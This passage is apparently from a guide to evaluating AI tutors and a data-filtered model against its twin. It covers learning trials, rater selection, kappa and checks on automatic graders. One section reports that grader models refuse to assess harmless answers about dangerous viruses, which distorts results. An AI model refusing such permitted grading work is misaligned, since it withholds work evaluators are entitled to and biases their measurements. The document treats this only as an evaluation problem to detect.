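High ratings don't guarantee that students learn more. The LearnLM team acknowledges that it is unclear how well its rubric results translate into learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns against treating rubric scores, simulated students' replies and delayed tests of real people as interchangeable evidence.

Even two groups of educators can disagree about the same conversations. In the arena study, educators who played the student thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o helped them equally, but the experts who read the conversations afterwards preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. Similarly, in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated a model's comments on English essays highly, but there was little overlap between the comments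 they rated highly and the ones students liked.

A later test, which students take without the model, is stronger evidence. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help after answering a maths question wrong. The help was a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message:

| Help after a mistake | Correct when retrying the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
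|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

When students retried the same question, the two kinds of tutoring produced nearly the same results, because almost everyone who had chatted with a tutor got it right. The gap was larger on the next topic, at 5.5 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so it could still be chance. An evaluator comparing a filtered model with its twin should likewise use new problems, because a student who read the factory answer could still correctly say which organ hepatitis B infects.

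In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with 2,383 students, using newly written questions in the style of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Participants took a test, spent an hour with either a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with different questions. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did. Its overall effect was statistically equivalent to that of human tutoring, though not on the verbal section alone.

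In a separate part of the study, 51 expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems and tended to prefer Anthropic's models. But among the strongest quarter of students on the quantitative section, four of the five highest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. This exploratory result for one group of students is weak evidence that experts favour the wrong tutors. The GRE tests reasoning and reading more than factual knowledge, so a biology filter might not affect scores on it.

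The studies in health education are smaller and less conclusive. In *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, a study in Sri Lanka, median scores rose from 4 to 7, with no significant difference between students who used AI with a tutor's guidance and the comparison group. Students were highly satisfied but had less trust in the AI's accuracy. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, pharmacy students who actively used an AI tutor scored higher than those who didn't. The difference was not significant, and keen students may have been more likely to use the tutor.

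A randomised trial avoids the problem of keen students, but what it measures depends on when students can use the model. Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, gave some teams ChatGPT during a simulated emergency and compared them with teams without it. This measures how well students perform with the model's help, not what they have learned from it. Srinivasa and colleagues cite reports that students can do worse once such tools are taken away.

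To measure what students learn from a filtered model, an evaluator could have both models write explanations for the same practice questions. *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions* cites evidence that medical students score higher on a re-test if they have read explanations of every option, not just the correct answer. The trial would run as follows:

1. Students take a short test and are then randomly given one model's explanations, without knowing which model wrote them.
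2. A week later they take a second test without the model, with new questions that require the mechanism. One might describe a woman with hepatitis B whose liver becomes inflamed after she stops taking a drug that suppresses the immune system, and ask why.
3. The evaluator then teaches everyone the correct mechanism, since some students may have learned an error.

If students' gains vary as much as those in StudentBench, a trial like this would need roughly 830 students per model to rule out a 2-point difference. Most evaluators will have to rely on expert ratings and run trials only on topics where the ratings suggest a loss.

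A cheaper intermediate measure is whether students act on an explanation. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) checks whether students used a programming tutor's feedback in their next submission, and whether they applied it correctly. A biology student could similarly rewrite an answer after reading the explanation. A specialist would have to mark the new answer, because a student who faithfully applied the factory explanation would get the mechanism wrong.

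### Choosing and preparing raters

The same rating procedure works for clinical cases, outbreak plans and explanations, but each needs different raters. Infectious-disease doctors should rate clinical answers, and people who have investigated outbreaks should rate outbreak plans. Explanations need a subject specialist to check the facts and a teacher to judge the level and clarity. The LearnLM raters had advanced degrees and at least two years' tutoring experience, but a history tutor with those qualifications might miss a biological error, such as the one about bursting liver cells.

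A degree doesn't guarantee that someone will spot a subtle error either. An evaluator can give applicants ten sample answers, five of which contain a planted error, and accept only applicants who find at least four of the errors and flag few of the correct answers. The chosen raters then mark another set of samples independently and compare their marks. If they interpreted a criterion differently, the evaluator rewrites it before the rating begins. None of the samples should appear in the test.

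Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, so the evaluator removes model names and gives all the answers the same formatting. The evaluator also shuffles the answers separately for each rater, so that tiredness doesn't affect one model more than the other. It also helps to hide which topics the filter affected, because raters who know might look harder for errors there.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026) shows how to check whether raters become stricter or more lenient over time. Thirty-one educators rated 38 tutoring cases in two rounds, several weeks apart. For the second round, the researchers replaced the model's output in some cases, left the control cases unchanged and reshuffled the order. The raters did not know which cases had changed. Lower marks for the unchanged cases in the second round would have meant that the raters had become stricter. The study also shows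 why to recruit extra raters. The researchers had planned for at least ten raters per case, but 20 of the 51 people they invited did not complete both rounds, and some cases ended up with only four ratings.

### Marks or preferences

Raters can mark each answer against a rubric, or see both models' answers to a question and choose the better one. Choosing is usually quicker and can pick up small differences. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, and raters may base it on style. The LearnLM team analysed 203 explanations in which people who had played the learner said why they preferred one tutor. The most common themes were how engaging the tutor was (72), its conversational style (67) and whether it gave away answers (50). The team also looked for accuracy, but it was not among the three most common themes.

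An evaluator can use both methods in the same session, as the LearnLM team did, by having raters mark each answer separately before comparing the two. The accuracy marks show whether the filtered model makes more errors, and the preferences show whether its teaching has become worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. If raters prefer the filtered model's answers but find more errors in them, the evaluator should report both results rather than average them.

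### Measuring agreement with kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two specialists check 100 explanations for serious errors:

| | Rater 2 finds an error | Rater 2 finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 finds an error | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Rater 1 finds none | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 explanations, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.85. If they had reported errors at the same rates but at random, both would find an error 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and neither would find one 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. The expected agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.65, and

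$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A rater who never reported an error would agree with Rater 1 on 80% of the explanations but would have a kappa of 0.

Agreement about teaching can be very low. About 60 education experts rated individual tutor messages for the first LearnLM report, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), using yes-or-no items such as whether a message promoted engagement. *SPHERE* (2025) reports that their agreement was 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for more than two raters.

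More raters can make up for some of this noise. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of about

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If we treat the 0.3 as *r*, the average rating has a reliability of 0.56 with three raters and 0.81 with ten. Many studies, including LearnLM's, use about three raters per conversation. That may be enough to compare two models over hundreds of conversations, but it is too few to judge the teaching quality of a single explanation.

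If two specialists disagree about whether a statement is true, a third can settle it by checking a textbook or guideline, but two teachers who disagree about whether an explanation is too simple may both be right. In the study of essay feedback, some raters who disagreed each confirmed their rating on review and gave a reason for it. The evaluator should average such ratings rather than push the raters to agree. The evaluator should also calculate kappa from the original ratings, because discussion makes agreement look higher than it was.

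### Checking an automatic grader

TutorBench has 15,220 criteria, and every new model has to be checked against all of them. Experts can't do all of that marking, so Srinivasa and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4 as a grader. They tested it on 250 conversations, with three human ratings for each criterion, and its F1 score against the majority human rating was 0.81. According to Scale Labs, the grader's agreement with humans averaged 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 between humans. HealthBench's grader likewise agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

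A grader can agree with experts on most criteria and still miss the errors that matter most here, which are serious false statements. Suppose experts and a grader both check 1,000 criteria, and 50 of the answers contain a serious false statement. If the grader is right on 930 of the other 950 but catches only 20 of the 50, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses 60% of the serious errors.

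Models seem to be worse at catching mistakes than at recognising correct work. On a maths-tutoring benchmark in the arena study, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 93.1% of students' correct answers but only 80.1% of their wrong ones. GPT-4o correctly judged 87.7% and 66.3%. Both models date from 2025 and were acting as tutors, so current graders may do better, but an evaluator should always measure the two rates separately.

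Some graders are too weak for the job. The *CSTutorBench* team first tried small language models and found them severely lenient. It then chose Claude Sonnet 4, which was closer to human ratings, and refined its instructions and rubric over four versions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers a larger test, with 2,458 rubric checks that humans had labelled, but they concern research reports and coding. For medicine and biology, evaluators will need their own:

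1. Have experts mark about 300 answers, half from each model, on topics the filter affected and on control topics.
2. Use 100 of them to improve the grader's instructions.
3. Measure kappa and the share of serious errors caught on the other 200, separately for each model and each group of topics.

The second and third steps need separate sets of answers. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), for example, adjusted its grader on 100 chats until the scores matched the researchers' own. Agreement on those chats would be high after that adjustment, so new chats are needed to test whether the improvement carries over.

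The same study warns that language models tend to give longer answers higher scores, and it added instructions to counter this. Evaluators can test for this bias by adding 100 words of true but useless text to some answers and grading them again. They can test for a bias towards fluency by having an editor rewrite the plain hepatitis B answer clumsily and leave the factory answer polished. A sound grader will still give the rewritten answer the higher score for accuracy.

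Models can also mark students' written answers on a later test, but using them this way calls for similar caution. The best models in the arena study gave the same score as experts 84.1% of the time on 2,000 answers from Ghanaian schools. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments* (Boies, 2026) compared feedback from ChatGPT-5 and instructors in three undergraduate biology courses. ChatGPT-5 and the instructors agreed moderately on drafts but often differed later.

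### Graders that refuse or share the gap

A grader model may refuse to assess answers about dangerous viruses, even when they are harmless. If the evaluator drops the refused items, the test will contain fewer questions on the topics that the filter affected most, and the loss will look smaller than it is. Counting refusals as failures would also be misleading, because it would penalise the answers for the grader's behaviour. The evaluator should record every refusal and send those answers to a human grader.

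A filtered grader is harder to detect because it scores every answer. It may accept the bursting liver cells for the same reason a filtered model might write about them. The gpt-oss models, for example, are free to download and would make cheap graders, but OpenAI filtered their training data too. Nobody appears to have measured how much this filtering affects grading.

The effect could be large. Suppose the filtered model makes a serious error in 30% of its explanations and its twin in 10%. If the grader catches 40% of the filtered model's errors and 90% of the twin's, the measured error rates will be 12% and 9%, a gap of 3 points instead of 20.

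To check for this, an evaluator can have specialists plant 50 errors in explanations of viral diseases and 50 equally subtle ones in explanations of heart disease. If the grader catches 45 of the heart errors but only 27 of the viral ones, it shouldn't grade virology unaided.

Giving the grader the correct mechanism will often help. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a maths benchmark, has its grader mark strictly against a rubric written for each problem. A biology rubric could state that the immune attack causes most of the liver damage in hepatitis B, so the grader would only have to compare the answer with the rubric. It could still miss errors that the rubric doesn't mention, so specialists should read a random sample of the answers it passes.
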